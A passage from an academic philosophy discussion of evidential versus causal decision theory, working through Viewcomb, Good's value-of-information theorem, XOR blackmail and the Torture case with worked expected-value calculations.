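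She will pay this even after the predictor has made its prediction and filled the box or left it empty. Binding herself cannot change the contents by then, but people who bind themselves to take one box do take one box, and 90% of people who take one box find the million. A causal reasoner would pay for the same arrangement only before the predictor made its prediction. The evidential reasoner wants it until she looks. If she could still undo it then, she would pay up to $1,000 to do so, whether the box was full or empty.

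An agent can bind herself with a deposit instead of by force. *Thoughts on the Transparent Newcomb's Problem*, a forum post, describes an agent who can put $1,001 in escrow before she sees the boxes and gets it back only if she takes one box. Once she looks, taking the second box would gain her $1,000 and lose her the $1,001, so she takes one box whatever she sees. The post reports finding no way to make an evidential reasoner choose this precommitment. But if the predictor is also 90% accurate about people who make the deposit, and she knows how she will choose afterwards, making the deposit raises her news value from $101,000 to $900,000, so she should make it.

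If the predictor predicts only what she would do on seeing a full box, she can do slightly better than binding herself to always take one box. She can bind herself to take only that box if it is full and both boxes if it is empty. This policy is worth 0.9 × $1,000,000 + 0.1 × $1,000 = $900,100, because she also gets the $1,000 when the predictor is wrong. In Viewcomb as Wells describes it, the 90% figure doesn't determine what this mixed policy is worth, since a person who follows it will make either prediction come true.

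Wells regards wanting to bind oneself as a separate problem for the theory. An evidential reasoner in Viewcomb would, if she could, make herself follow the rule he considers irrational. Like Meacham, he makes exceptions for agents who expect to become irrational, lose information or change their values, and perhaps for those who face infinitely many decisions. None of these exceptions applies in Viewcomb.

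### Good's theorem

The usual reason for thinking that nobody should pay to avoid free information is a theorem that the statistician I. J. Good published in 1967. Good was answering A. J. Ayer's question of why we should make new observations. He proved that, on certain assumptions, an agent never lowers her expected utility by making a free observation before she chooses, and that she raises it if there is some chance that the observation will show another act to be better than the one she would have chosen. Skyrms reports in *The Value of Knowledge* that the statistician Leonard Savage had proved a form of the theorem in 1954, and that Frank Ramsey had sketched a version in an unpublished manuscript in the 1920s.

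Skyrms sets out the assumptions. The observation must be free, and making it must not affect the relevant facts or the available acts. He illustrates a violation with an Abbott and Costello film, in which Costello is supposed to keep a match dry and lights it to make sure. The agent must also know that she will update by conditionalization and then choose the act with the highest expected utility. Her expected utilities must weight the possible facts by their unconditional probabilities, as causal value does.

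Let I stand for the possible observations, exactly one of which she will make, and let U(A, I) be the expected utility that act A will have for her if she observes I. The present expected utility of A is the average of the U(A, I), weighted by P(I). So:

Value of choosing now = the maximum over acts A of [Σ P(I) × U(A, I)]

Value of looking first = Σ P(I) × [the maximum over acts A of U(A, I)]

Suppose A* is the act she would choose now. Given any observation, the best act is at least as good as A*. Averaging the values of both over the possible observations, with weights P(I), shows that looking first is at least as good as choosing A* now. It is strictly better if another act beats A* given some observation with positive probability.

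Ahmed and Salow illustrate the theorem in *Don't Look Now* with a $1 bet on a racehorse. Suppose the bettor stands to win or lose $1 and gives the horse a 50% chance of winning. A tipster is equally likely to forecast a win or a loss. She thinks the horse has a 70% chance if he forecasts a win and a 30% chance if he forecasts a loss. Without the tip, the bet has an expected value of zero. If she hears the tip first, she can choose to bet only when he forecasts a win, for an expected value of 0.5 × ($0.70 − $0.30) = $0.20.

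### Where the proof fails for news value

The proof uses the same weights, P(I), for choosing now and for looking first. News value uses different weights for the two, because both the act and the decision to look can be evidence about what the agent would observe. In Viewcomb:

| | Predictor's box full | Predictor's box empty | News value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take one box without looking | 90% chance of $1,000,000 | 10% chance of $0 | $900,000 |
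| Look, then take both | 10% chance of $1,001,000 | 90% chance of $1,000 | $101,000 |

The table ignores the fee. In each column, the act she would choose after looking is $1,000 better than taking one box, so that part of Good's proof still holds. The next step, where we weight each column by the probability of its observation and add up, fails. Looking would be worth $1,000 more than not looking if the chance of a full box were the same in both rows, but it is 90% in one row and 10% in the other, so looking is worth $799,000 less. The weights depend on the act, which also produced the gap between Mary's present and expected later valuations.

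In his blog post *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, Schwarz states the condition that an evidential reasoner would need. Each possible observation must be as probable given that she looks as it is given that she performs any particular act without looking. He also shows that Good's formula can give the wrong value for looking when this condition fails. Suppose she is sure that she will refuse to look and will take one box, so she is 90% confident that the predictor's box is full. The formula then gives looking a value of 0.9 × $1,001,000 + 0.1 × $1,000 = $901,000. But she should expect less given that she looks, because she would then take both boxes, and people who take both usually find the predictor's box empty.

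Good's theorem is still valid for agents who meet its assumptions, and none of this refutes evidential decision theory by itself. An evidential reasoner doesn't accept that her acts should be valued with unconditional probabilities, so she can't be expected to accept a theorem that assumes they should. A critic needs a further reason to think that refusing the information is irrational.

### From Gibbard and Harper to Maher

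Viewcomb combines two ideas that philosophers developed separately. One is that an agent might know what is in the opaque box before she chooses. *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility* (Gibbard and Harper, 1978) describes a variant in which the subject first takes the contents of the opaque box, learns what they are, and then decides whether to take the $1,000 as well. Every subject in this variant learns the contents, so it tests how an agent chooses after looking but not whether she would want to look.

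The other idea is that free information can have a negative value. Skyrms cites a 1980 paper by Adams and Rosenkrantz and his own 1982 paper for the fact that Good's theorem fails in Jeffrey's theory. In *The Value of Knowledge* (1990), he uses Newcomb's problem to show this failure. The experimenter offers the subject a peek at the contents and warns her that the predictions are just as accurate for people who receive this offer. Skyrms thinks an evidential reasoner will presumably refuse. He doesn't work out how much she would pay to avoid looking.

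Skyrms also applies the point to information that an agent can get from her own deliberation. Some defenders of evidential decision theory hope that it will recommend taking both boxes once it requires acts to be ratifiable. They argue that an agent who is about to take one box can treat this inclination as evidence about the prediction. Her act would then give her no further evidence about the contents, so she would switch to taking both boxes. Skyrms replies that even if this is right, she still has to decide whether to update on her inclination and recalculate. If she expects to end up taking both boxes, recalculating is bad news for the same reason that peeking is. So an agent who maximizes news value may prefer to act before she updates on her inclination.

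Skyrms argues that Good's theorem holds for causal decision theory as long as the observation changes neither how much the agent values the outcomes nor how likely she thinks each outcome is given her act and the facts outside her influence. Maher (1990) shows that causal decision theory, too, may recommend against making a free observation if evidence from a "symptomatic" act will influence a later choice. A symptomatic act is evidence for a state that it has no tendency to cause.

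An example in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* shows how this can happen. An agent must choose between a black box and a white box. She may first look out of the window to see whether it is raining, which has nothing to do with the prizes. If the predictor expected her to look, it put $1 in the black box and nothing in the white one. If it expected her not to look, it put $2 in the white box and nothing in the black one. She is 50% confident that it expected her to look. If she doesn't look, she takes the white box, which has a causal value of 0.5 × $2 = $1. If she looks, she will become confident that the predictor expected it, so she will take the black box. Beforehand, the black box has a causal value of only 0.5 × $1 = $0.50, so she would pay up to 50 cents not to look.

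Skyrms's conditions don't rule this case out. The problem is that the agent learns that she looked as well as what the weather is like, and the proof covers only the weather. A causal reasoner doesn't have this problem in Viewcomb, because she would take the $1,000 whatever she learned about the contents.

Maher adds that causal decision theory never recommends against free observation if the agent can control her future choices. In the rain case, she could look and then take the white box as planned. An evidential reasoner gains less from this control. Controlling her later choice would make looking harmless in Viewcomb, where the only bad news about looking is that she will take both boxes afterwards. But suppose the predictor in the rain case is 90% reliable about who looks. Taking the white box without looking is then worth 0.9 × $2 = $1.80 to her, while the best plan that includes looking,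 taking the black box, is worth 0.9 × $1 = $0.90. She avoids the window even if she can control what she does next, because looking is itself bad news about the prizes.

### Ahmed and Salow on the point of looking

Ahmed and Salow deny that one should always look when looking is free. They replace Good's theorem with a principle they call Conditionality. Under this principle, a rational agent will make her act depend on the true answer to any question whenever she can freely do so. For example, someone betting on a coin toss could make her bet depend on whether it rains tomorrow. She would then have four plans, including betting on heads whatever the weather and betting on tails whatever the weather. Since she can always pick one of these constant plans, the extra plans can't make her worse off by her present standard.

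An agent can make her act depend on a fact without learning it. Ahmed and Salow suggest programming a computer to place the bet according to a fact that only the computer can detect. Looking for herself is another way to make her act depend on the fact, and on their view looking is rational only when it does this.

They give two kinds of case in which it doesn't. One involves an unmarked clock face with a single hand that can point in any of 60 directions. An observer who glances at it can tell the hand's position only to within one place. She can bet that the position is odd or that it is even, and each bet costs 60 cents and pays $1. If the hand is at 53, her evidence leaves open 52, 53 and 54. Two of these are even, so she becomes about 67% confident that the position is even and buys the losing bet. The same thing happens wherever the hand is. Before she looks, she can work out that looking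 would cost her 60 cents, so she does better neither to look nor to bet.

Their other case is the Allais paradox. Many people prefer $1 million for certain to a gamble with an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. But they prefer a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million. If a lottery with 100 equally likely numbers decides the outcomes, the options in each choice differ on only 11 of those numbers. Someone with these preferences who learned that the draw was one of the 11 would face the same choice in both cases, between $1 million for certain and a 10 in 11 chance of $5 million. Whichever she then preferred, she would go against one of her original preferences. So in one of the two cases, she has reason not to find out whether the draw is among the 11 before she chooses. Ahmed and Salow use the name Equivalence for the assumption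 that learning the answer and then choosing leads to the same result as choosing a plan in advance, and that assumption fails here.

Neither case involves a predictor, and Ahmed and Salow don't apply their principle to evidential decision theory. But their principle suggests a reply an evidential reasoner could give in Viewcomb. She would let a machine look in the predictor's box and choose for her, since she could program it to take one box whatever it found. If she looked herself, she would take both boxes whatever she saw. Her act would depend on the contents no more than if she hadn't looked, and she now thinks taking both boxes is worse than taking one. So looking isn't a way to do what Conditionality recommends.

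The reply answers someone who thinks it is always absurd to refuse free information. The evidential reasoner does not object to knowing what is in the box, and if she could bind herself to take one box, she would be indifferent to looking. Isaacs and Levinstein find her payment less troubling than one that affects no later decision, because she is at least preventing an act that she expects to be worse.

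It doesn't explain why her later self should choose differently. Equivalence fails for her because she would now plan to take one box whatever she sees, but after looking she will take both. This is the same disagreement that made her want to bind herself. A causal reasoner in Viewcomb has no such disagreement once the prediction has been made. If she had to program the machine, she would have it take both boxes whatever it found, as she would herself.

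The comparison with the clock doesn't help much, because looking at the clock gives the observer misleading evidence, and anyone who saw the hand clearly would tell her not to place the bet. An evidential reasoner who looks in the predictor's box gets complete and accurate information about the prizes. The Allais paradox is a better comparison. People with the usual Allais preferences care about how a gamble's risks fit together, and an evidential reasoner likewise evaluates a plan as a whole, since what she would do after looking is evidence about what she will see. But philosophers disagree about whether the Allais preferences are rational, and Ahmed and Salow take no position on this. If those preferences are irrational, the comparison does little to defend evidential reasoners.

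Conditionality therefore only redescribes the oddity. To defend paying the fee, an evidential reasoner has to argue that her valuation before looking is the right one for deciding whether to look, even though she will reject it whatever she sees. Her best argument is that people who pay $1 and take one box mostly leave with a million, while people who look mostly leave with $1,000. This is the original argument for one-boxing, so someone who rejects it when the box is closed has no new reason to accept it here.

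## XOR blackmail: paying a letter-writer who changes nothing

In Viewcomb, an evidential reasoner pays to avoid information because it would lead her to make the causal reasoner's choice. In XOR blackmail, information has the opposite effect. She and a causal reasoner agree in advance that she should keep her money. Then a letter arrives and she pays, although she doesn't think paying will improve anything.

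### From a stock trader to a homeowner

Nate Soares and Benja Fallenstein published the original version in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, under the name Evidential Blackmail. Their agent is an AI system that plays the stock market. It has heard rumors about the head of a company it invests in, and it thinks there is a 0.4% chance of a scandal that would cost it $150 million. A researcher with a reputation for honesty has the agent's source code and can predict perfectly how it would respond to a message. He finds out whether there is a scandal, then sends the agent a message only if there is no scandal and it will respond by paying him $100 million, or if there is a scandal and it won't pay. The message explains this procedure and asks for the money.

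If the agent gets the message and pays, there is no scandal, so it loses only the $100 million payment. If it refuses, there is a scandal, and it loses $150 million. An agent that follows evidential decision theory therefore pays. Soares and Fallenstein object that paying does not affect whether there is a scandal, so the $100 million is wasted. An agent that would pay loses $100 million in the 99.6% of cases without a scandal and $150 million in the rest, for an average loss of $100.2 million. An agent that would refuse loses money only when there is a scandal, for an average loss of $600,000.

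In *Functional Decision Theory*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Soares replace the trader with a homeowner who has heard a rumor that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. An honest predictor who wants her money learns whether the rumor is true and predicts whether she would pay him $1,000 on receiving his letter. He sends the letter, which explains his rule, if and only if either the house has no termites and she will pay, or it has termites and she won't. Soares and Levinstein (2017) use the same letter in *Cheating Death in Damascus*. They call the counterexamples to evidential and causal decision theory "fatal" in their abstract, but dropped the word from the abstract of the journal version (Levinstein and Soares 2020).

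"XOR" is short for "exclusive or", which means that exactly one of two statements is true. Yudkowsky objects to the word "blackmail" because it normally means threatening to harm someone unless they pay. This letter-writer didn't bring the termites, won't bring any if the homeowner refuses to pay, and won't remove any if she pays.

The case matters to people who think evidential reasoners are right about Newcomb's problem. According to *New paper* (2017), an announcement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky and Soares worked, evidential decision theory succeeds in Newcomb's problem, the prisoner's dilemma between twins, and Death in Damascus, but fails in XOR blackmail. The philosopher David Lewis objected in 1981 that the theory recommends "an irrational policy of managing the news". Isaacs and Levinstein agree, but they don't think Newcomb's problem proves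 it, since some rival theories also recommend taking one box there. They argue instead from a case in which an agent pays to change what a signal shows.

### Four combinations, two for each policy

Termites may be present or absent, and a letter may or may not come. If the predictor never errs, the homeowner's policy leaves only two of these four combinations possible:

| | Termites | No termites |
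|---|---|---|
| She would pay | No letter, loses $1,000,000 | Letter, loses $1,000 |
| She would refuse | Letter, loses $1,000,000 | No letter, loses nothing |

The letter is good news for someone who would pay, because it comes only when her house is clean. It is bad news for someone who would refuse, because it comes only when she has termites. But her policy makes no difference to how likely termites are. Suppose the chance is 1% either way. Before any letter comes, the news values of the two policies are:

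Pay if a letter comes: −(0.01 × $1,000,000 + 0.99 × $1,000) = −$10,990

Refuse if a letter comes: −(0.01 × $1,000,000 + 0.99 × $0) = −$10,000

An evidential reasoner therefore wants to be someone who refuses. A causal reasoner agrees.

Once the letter has come, only the two cells with a letter remain. If she pays, she is in the top right cell and loses $1,000. If she refuses, she is in the bottom left cell and loses $1,000,000. So an evidential reasoner pays. A causal reasoner refuses, because whatever her probability of termites is, paying won't change it and will cost her $1,000.

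The letter creates an evidential link between refusing to pay and having termites, whereas in Viewcomb, seeing inside the box screened off the agent's act from its contents. Such a link appears whenever we select cases by a rule that depends on two unrelated facts. Suppose a college gives scholarships to students who are good at either sport or mathematics, but not both. Even if the two talents are unrelated among students in general, a scholarship holder who is bad at sport must be good at mathematics. The predictor likewise selects homeowners by a rule that depends on whether they would pay and whether they have termites, so anyone who receives a letter and refuses to pay must have termites.

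The half of the letter-writer's rule that covers people who refuse costs him nothing when he deals with an evidential reasoner, because she would pay and so he never sends her a letter under it. But she pays only because the rule includes that half. If he sent letters only to people with clean houses who were going to pay, a letter would show that her house was clean, and she would have no reason to fear what refusing might indicate.

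### The price of the disagreement

Before any letter comes, an evidential reasoner would pay up to $10,990 − $10,000 = $990 to bind herself to refuse. She would pay the same amount to have someone throw such letters away unread, since she can't pay in response to a letter she never sees. Binding is better if an early warning would help her, because she could still read the letter and call an exterminator.

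If she has bound herself and a letter then comes, she will want to be released. If she stays bound, she will refuse to pay, which means that she has termites and loses $1,000,000, whereas if she is released, she can pay and lose only $1,000. So she would pay up to $999,000 for her release, about a thousand times what she would have paid for the binding. This assumes that the predictor would have foreseen the release. If he based his prediction on the binding and didn't expect her to be released, then the letter shows that she has termites either way, and the release is worth nothing to her.

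Her change of mind differs from Mary's in Newcomb's problem. Mary will prefer both boxes whatever she sees, but the homeowner's preference depends on whether a letter comes. If none comes, the news that she would have refused is good news, because it means that she has no termites. Her present preference for refusing takes both possibilities into account:

Pay: 0.99 × (−$1,000) + 0.01 × (−$1,000,000) = −$10,990

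Refuse: 0.01 × (−$1,000,000) + 0.99 × $0 = −$10,000

The first term in each line covers the case in which a letter comes. The probability in each term is the weight P(I | A) from the formula for news value, with the policy in place of the act. Paying looks much better if a letter comes and much worse if none does, but refusing has the higher total once the two cases are weighted.

The best policy usually picks the best act for each possible observation, because otherwise one could improve it by changing only what it says to do after that observation. This reasoning assumes that the change doesn't affect how likely the observation is, but here it does. If the homeowner switches from refusing to paying, the chance that a letter comes rises from 1% to 99%. She loses far less when a letter comes, but she now has termites whenever one doesn't. Her overall chance of termites stays at 1%, and she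 has added a 99% chance of losing $1,000. As Soares and Levinstein put it, paying simply changes when the letter comes.

### A predictor who makes mistakes

In a footnote, Yudkowsky and Soares say that they make the predictor infallible only to simplify the exposition, and that substituting a fallible one is trivial. Suppose the predictor is right about 90% of people who would pay and 90% of people who would refuse, whether or not they have termites. He sends a letter if he predicts payment and finds no termites, or predicts refusal and finds termites.

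If the homeowner would pay, a letter comes with probability 0.99 × 0.9 = 0.891 when combined with a clean house, and with probability 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001 when combined with termites. The chance of termites given that she receives a letter and pays is therefore 0.001 / 0.892, or about 0.1%. If she would refuse, the corresponding probabilities are 0.99 × 0.1 = 0.099 and 0.01 × 0.9 = 0.009. The chance of termites given that she receives a letter and refuses is 0.009 / 0.108, or about 8.3%. Her expected losses are:

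| | Infallible predictor | 90% reliable predictor |
|---|---|---|
| Policy of paying, before any letter | $10,990 | $10,892 |
| Policy of refusing, before any letter | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| Paying, with the letter in hand | $1,000 | $2,121 |
| Refusing, with the letter in hand | $1,000,000 | $83,333 |

She still pays the letter-writer, and she would still have paid up to $892 beforehand to stop herself from doing so. Once she has the letter, she would pay up to $81,212 to be released from a commitment to refuse.

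She would pay the same amount to avoid a free termite inspection. Whether the inspector told her that the house was infested or clean, she would keep her $1,000, since paying would no longer be evidence about termites. Accepting the inspection therefore means that she will refuse to pay, and among people who receive the letter, those who refuse have an 8.3% chance of termites, so she prefers to pay without looking. This is the same problem as Viewcomb, except that the letter created the situation.

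With these figures, an evidential reasoner pays as long as the predictor's accuracy is above about 51.3%. Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, argues that Newcomb scenarios with no fantastic elements are feasible if the predictions only have to be good enough for evidential decision theory to recommend one box. Similarly, the predictions behind the letter only have to be good enough for the theory to recommend paying. But the homeowner must also believe that the predictor follows his rule, and the request for money is a reason to doubt that.

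### The tickle defense

Some evidentialists think that their theory, properly applied, never recommends acts that are merely signs of good news. Ellery Eells developed the best-known argument for this view in the 1980s. Khan (2023), in *Metatickles and Death in Damascus*, explains it using a case in which a gene causes both lung cancer and a taste for cigarettes, but smoking itself doesn't cause cancer. A simple evidential reasoner who would enjoy smoking still abstains, because smoking would be evidence that she has the gene.

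Eells replies that the gene can affect her choice only through her beliefs and desires, since these are what a rational agent acts on. Let T be a complete description of them, C the proposition that she has the gene, A the proposition that she smokes, and S the proposition that she gets cancer. Once we know T, learning whether she has the gene tells us nothing more about whether she will smoke:

P(A | T & C) = P(A | T & not-C)

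Probabilistic independence is symmetrical. So, once we know T, learning that she smokes tells us nothing more about whether she has the gene. Since smoking was evidence of cancer only by being evidence of the gene, it follows that:

P(S | A & T) = P(S | T)

If she knows her own beliefs and desires, smoking is no longer bad news, and she can enjoy it. *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* (Huttegger, 2023) explains the name of the argument with an agent who feels a tickle in her little finger exactly when the opaque box contains a million. The tickle screens off her act from the contents. When there is no literal tickle, knowledge of one's own beliefs and desires, which Eells calls a "metatickle", is supposed to screen off the act instead.

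Skyrms modeled how an agent could acquire such knowledge by deliberating. She becomes more confident that she will perform whichever act currently has the higher news value, and as she does, her act gives her less evidence about the prediction. With the usual prizes in Newcomb's problem, taking one box has the higher news value as long as the million is more than 0.1 percentage points likelier given that she takes one box than given that she takes both. An agent who is leaning towards one box becomes surer of it until the difference shrinks to 0.1 points. The two acts then have equal news value and deliberation stops, with the agent almost sure that she will take one box. So self-knowledge doesn't reliably lead her to take both boxes, although Eells had hoped it would.

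Huttegger answers that she has no reason to stop examining her attitudes just because two acts are tied. As long as her act is still evidence about the prediction, she may have more to learn about herself. If she continues, the difference falls below 0.1 points and two-boxing moves ahead. He concedes that this fails for an agent who thinks the predictor knows more about how she makes decisions than she can discover by deliberating. But such an agent has to believe that something other than her beliefs, desires and decision rule influences what she does. Khan finds another limit in Death in Damascus, where Huttegger's model yields no settled answer on one plausible account of how the evidential link disappears.

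Lewis accepted that if Eells was right, a fully rational agent couldn't face a Newcomb problem, but he objected that a decision theory should also advise people who know themselves imperfectly. Huttegger replies that we should compare the best versions of the two theories, which means comparing them for agents who can fully apply them.

### Whether self-knowledge helps with the letter

Soares and Levinstein say they chose the letter over the more familiar smoking case partly because it is immune to the tickle defense. The smoking case also requires an agent who is unsure of her own desires, whereas the homeowner can know exactly what she wants. According to *Functional Decision Theory*, the defense doesn't help an evidential reasoner here, because she pays even with perfect self-knowledge. She still knows that the letter is true, which means she has termites if she refuses to pay.

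This is right about the letter from an infallible predictor, but his infallibility explains why. Suppose the homeowner's beliefs and desires leave some small chance of either act, perhaps because her hand might slip as she writes the check. An infallible predictor foresees the slip, so her act gives her evidence about his prediction beyond what her beliefs and desires provide. The same is true of Newcomb's problem with an infallible predictor, where anyone who takes one box will find the million, whatever she knew about herself beforehand. The letter is therefore no more immune to the tickle defense than Newcomb's problem with an equally good predictor.

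Substituting a fallible predictor therefore matters when the tickle defense is at issue. Suppose the predictor judges people by their beliefs and desires, and gets 10% of people wrong because he sometimes misreads those attitudes. If the homeowner knows her own attitudes completely, her act gives her no further evidence about his prediction, and so none about termites, because the act and the termites were connected only through his prediction. Once she receives the letter, her chance of termites is 8.3% if she has the attitudes of someone who refuses and 0.1% if she has those of someone who pays, whether or not she actually pays. Paying would waste $1,000 in either case, so she refuses.

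Defenders of evidential decision theory can thus use the tickle defense against many realistic versions of the letter. But they must then also accept that a self-aware evidential reasoner has no reason to take only one box in Newcomb's problem when the predictor is fallible and works in the same way. The defense would make her more stable by removing her disagreement with causal decision theory. It doesn't help evidentialists who think that taking one box is rational, and the rest of this discussion concerns them.

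### Ratifiability and acts with probability zero

Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that Jeffrey's requirement that acts be ratifiable can't save the homeowner from paying. An act is ratifiable if it still looks best to an agent who is already sure she will perform it. If the homeowner is sure she will pay, she thinks her house is clean, but refusing would still be evidence of termites, so paying looks better by $999,000. If she is sure she will refuse, she thinks she has termites, but paying would be evidence that she doesn't, so paying looks better by the same amount. Only paying is therefore ratifiable.

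As with the tickle defense, the result depends on what the predictor can foresee. On one interpretation of Jeffrey's test, an act is ratifiable if an agent who has decided on it would not do better to perform another. Suppose the prediction matches her decision even if she then fails to carry it out. If she has decided to pay, her house has no termites, and she would save $1,000 by not paying. If she has decided to refuse, it has termites, and she would lose another $1,000 by paying. So only refusing is ratifiable. But if she acted against her decision, the letter would be false, which cannot happen if the predictor is infallible.

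Yudkowsky and Soares see one way for an evidential reasoner to avoid paying an infallible predictor, which is to assign probability zero to paying. On the standard definition, the probability of termites given that she pays is the probability of both together divided by the probability that she pays. If she is certain that she won't pay, the divisor is zero, so the news value of paying is undefined and refusing is the only act with a value. Near certainty isn't enough, because if there is even a one-in-a-billion chance that she will pay, paying has a news value of −$1,000, since the house is free of termites in every case in which she receives the letter and pays.

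They don't regard this as a defense of the theory. Following Joyce, they argue that a theory of rational choice can't be correct if it works only after someone else has identified the best act and convinced the agent that she will choose it. They also describe the Cosmic Ray Problem, which shows how much can depend on an agent's expectations about herself. She can take $1 or $100. There is a tiny chance that a cosmic ray will make her do the opposite of what she would otherwise do, and if it does, she will need a $1,000 medical check. If she is nearly sure that she will take the $1, then taking the $100 is a sign that a ray has hit her. The news value of taking the $100 is therefore $100 − $1,000 = −$900, so she takes the $1, as she expected to.

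In *On Functional Decision Theory*, a version of his referee report on the paper, Schwarz disputes the claim that evidential decision theory tells agents to do whatever they are certain they will do. He points out that many people, from Kolmogorov to Alan Hájek, have argued that probabilities conditional on a proposition with probability zero can be well defined. Even if the news value of an act were undefined, he sees no reason to think any number is greater than it.

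Schwarz intends this as a correction in the theory's favor, and it does make evidential reasoners less absurd in cases like the choice between $1 and $100. But it also removes their way to avoid paying the letter-writer. If the probability of termites given that she pays is well defined even when she is certain to refuse, its obvious value is zero, because the letter is true. Paying is then worth −$1,000 and refusing −$1,000,000, so by her own theory she should pay, which conflicts with her certainty that she would refuse.

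### The case for paying

An evidentialist can start her defense of paying by pointing out that, if the predictor is infallible, only two outcomes are possible once she has the letter. Either she pays and has no termites, losing $1,000, or she refuses and has termites, losing $1,000,000. A causal reasoner argues against paying because it would mean losing $1,001,000 instead of $1,000,000 if there are termites, and $1,000 instead of nothing if there are none. But it seems odd to reject the smaller loss because of a comparison with outcomes she has ruled out.

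Yudkowsky and Soares agree with the causal reasoner's choice but find her thinking defective. Suppose she has refused to pay and found termites. She will say that if she had paid, she would still have received the letter and had termites, and would have lost another $1,000. But then a supposedly infallible predictor would have made a mistake.

Their own theory, functional decision theory, gives a different reason for refusing. A functional decision theorist asks what would happen if her decision procedure gave a different output, and assumes that the output of the predictor's model of that procedure would change with it. If her procedure led her to pay on receiving the letter, the predictor would send it when her house was clean and not when it was infested. Termites would be just as likely either way, so she refuses. An evidentialist will answer that the homeowner is already holding the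 letter, so she has no use for a policy that would have kept it from coming.

The homeowner can pay without believing that paying kills termites. Ahmed holds that agents should see themselves as choosing between worlds that differ in their pasts as well as in their futures. If she pays, she learns that the house was clean all along. The evidentialist says that if she cares which world she is in, $1,000 is a small difference between them. Evidential reasoners defend taking one box in Newcomb's problem the same way, so anyone who accepts the argument there needs a reason to reject it here.

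Frequencies can also seem to support paying. Imagine 100,000 homeowners who would pay and 100,000 who would refuse:

| | Would pay | Would refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Receive a letter | 99,000 people, each loses $1,000 | 1,000 people, each loses $1,000,000 |
| Receive no letter | 1,000 people, each loses $1,000,000 | 99,000 people, who lose nothing |
| Average loss | $10,990 | $10,000 |

Among people who receive the letter, those who pay lose a thousandth as much as those who refuse. An evidentialist can say that this is the relevant comparison because the homeowner knows she has received it, and she would be ignoring evidence if she compared herself with people who haven't.

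A critic will answer that the payers and refusers who receive letters aren't comparable groups. Nearly all payers have houses that would have been clean anyway, and they receive letters because their houses are clean. The refusers who receive letters are the unlucky 1% of a group that does slightly better overall. Similarly, in a hospital that treats only serious injuries, patients who wore helmets may be no healthier than those who didn't. This wouldn't show that helmets are useless, because many people who wore them never needed the hospital.

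This answer is stronger here than it would be in Newcomb's problem. There, people who take one box do better on average across everyone who faces the problem, so an evidential reasoner doesn't have to restrict the comparison to people who made a particular observation. Here she does, because among everyone who might receive a letter, those who would pay lose more. The letter therefore separates two reasons for taking one box in Newcomb's problem. One is that people who do so usually end up richer, an argument that also matters for sequences of choices but gives no similar reason to pay the letter-writer. The other is that taking one box has the higher news value, and someone who takes one box for that reason should also pay. An evidential reasoner might still refuse if she thought she could be a simulation in the predictor's mind, but her reason would then be uncertainty about who she is.

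Soares and Levinstein acknowledge that some readers will be tempted to pay, and they hope the temptation will fade. Schwarz thinks critics overstate how widely philosophers agree about such cases. He suspects that Ahmed doesn't think evidential decision theory ever goes wrong. Neal wrote in 2026 that 57 years of debate had produced no consensus on Newcomb's problem, so the letter is unlikely to settle the matter for people who already think news value is the right measure of a choice.

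An evidentialist who accepts paying still has to explain the $990. She can say that each preference was correct on the evidence she had at the time, and that people often change their minds when they learn something. But people don't usually object in advance to a change of mind they can foresee in full detail. Before the letter comes, the homeowner can already know what it will say, that it will be true, and how she will reason when she reads it. Yet she still doesn't think she should pay when it arrives, and she would spend money to make sure she doesn't. The case for paying once she has the letter gives her no reason to stop wanting to bind herself before it comes.

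## Paying to change what a signal shows

The homeowner pays a letter-writer who does nothing about her termites. This seems to fit Lewis's charge that evidential decision theory "commends the ostrich as rational", though Lewis was thinking of Newcomb's problem. He explains in *Why Ain'cha Rich?* that two-boxers think they have no choice between taking the million and leaving it. On that view, one-boxing adds only the good news that the million is probably there.

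Isaacs and Levinstein want to test the charge with a case in which evidential decision theory recommends something plainly unreasonable and its main rivals don't. Taking one box is a weaker test because someone can do it without managing the news. Functional decision theorists, for example, take one box because they think their decision procedure influences the prediction. They may be wrong about that, but they don't take one box for what that indicates.

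Some attention to news may be harmless. Gallow (2020), in *The Causal Decision Theorist's Guide to Managing the News*, argues that evidential decision theory is wrong about which news an agent should manage. On his theory, an agent should care about the news that an act would make things worse, but ignore news about how good things were before she acted. The clearest case against evidential reasoners would therefore be one in which they pay for good news about something already settled.

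### A coin, two lights and a dollar

Isaacs and Levinstein call their case Torture. John's captors toss a fair coin in private. If it lands heads, they will eventually free him unharmed, and if it lands tails, they will torture him. Before he learns which, he spends two rounds in a cell, and in each round a light flashes. The light has a 90% chance of being green if the coin landed heads, and a 90% chance of being red if it landed tails.

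Whenever John sees red, he can pay $1 to rig the device so that any later light will be red too. The captors then erase his memory of the round. So when he sees red, he doesn't know whether this is round 1 or 2, or whether he has already rigged the light. He is certain that he always decides the same way when he sees red. He cares a little about money and far more about avoiding torture.

If John doesn't pay, no light is ever rigged, and a red light makes torture 90% likely. If he does pay, a red light may be the second of two reds or a red that followed a green. After two reds, torture is still 90% likely, because the second light was rigged to be red and adds no evidence. After green and then red, torture is 50% likely, because neither light was rigged and their evidence cancels out. John can't tell which sequence he is in, so his probability of torture given that he pays lies between 50%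 and 90%. An evidential reasoner therefore pays if the difference is worth the money. Causal and functional decision theorists keep the dollar, because paying has no influence on the coin.

Rigging a future light can be good news about the present one because John doesn't know which round he is in. If he knew that this was round 1, paying wouldn't be good news, since torture would be 90% likely whether he paid or not. But this may be round 2, and paying now indicates that he also paid in round 1 if he saw red there. In that case, the red light in front of him is weaker evidence of torture than it seems.

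Isaacs and Levinstein compare John's case to a company that warns people of a migraine the day before it comes. For an extra fee, the company will send some false warnings at random. Nobody should buy the false warnings, and an evidential reasoner wouldn't, because she would have just as many migraines. But once a warning arrives, she would be glad to learn that she had bought them. John pays now to get evidence that he paid in the past.

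### Bright and dim lights

This argument assumes that seeing red affects John's beliefs about the coin in the usual way. Some philosophers would deny this because John has self-locating uncertainty, which is uncertainty about who or when one is rather than what the world is like. According to what Michael Titelbaum calls the Relevance Limiting Thesis, only evidence about what the world is like should affect beliefs about it. On this view, when John sees red, all he learns about the world is that he sees red at least once.

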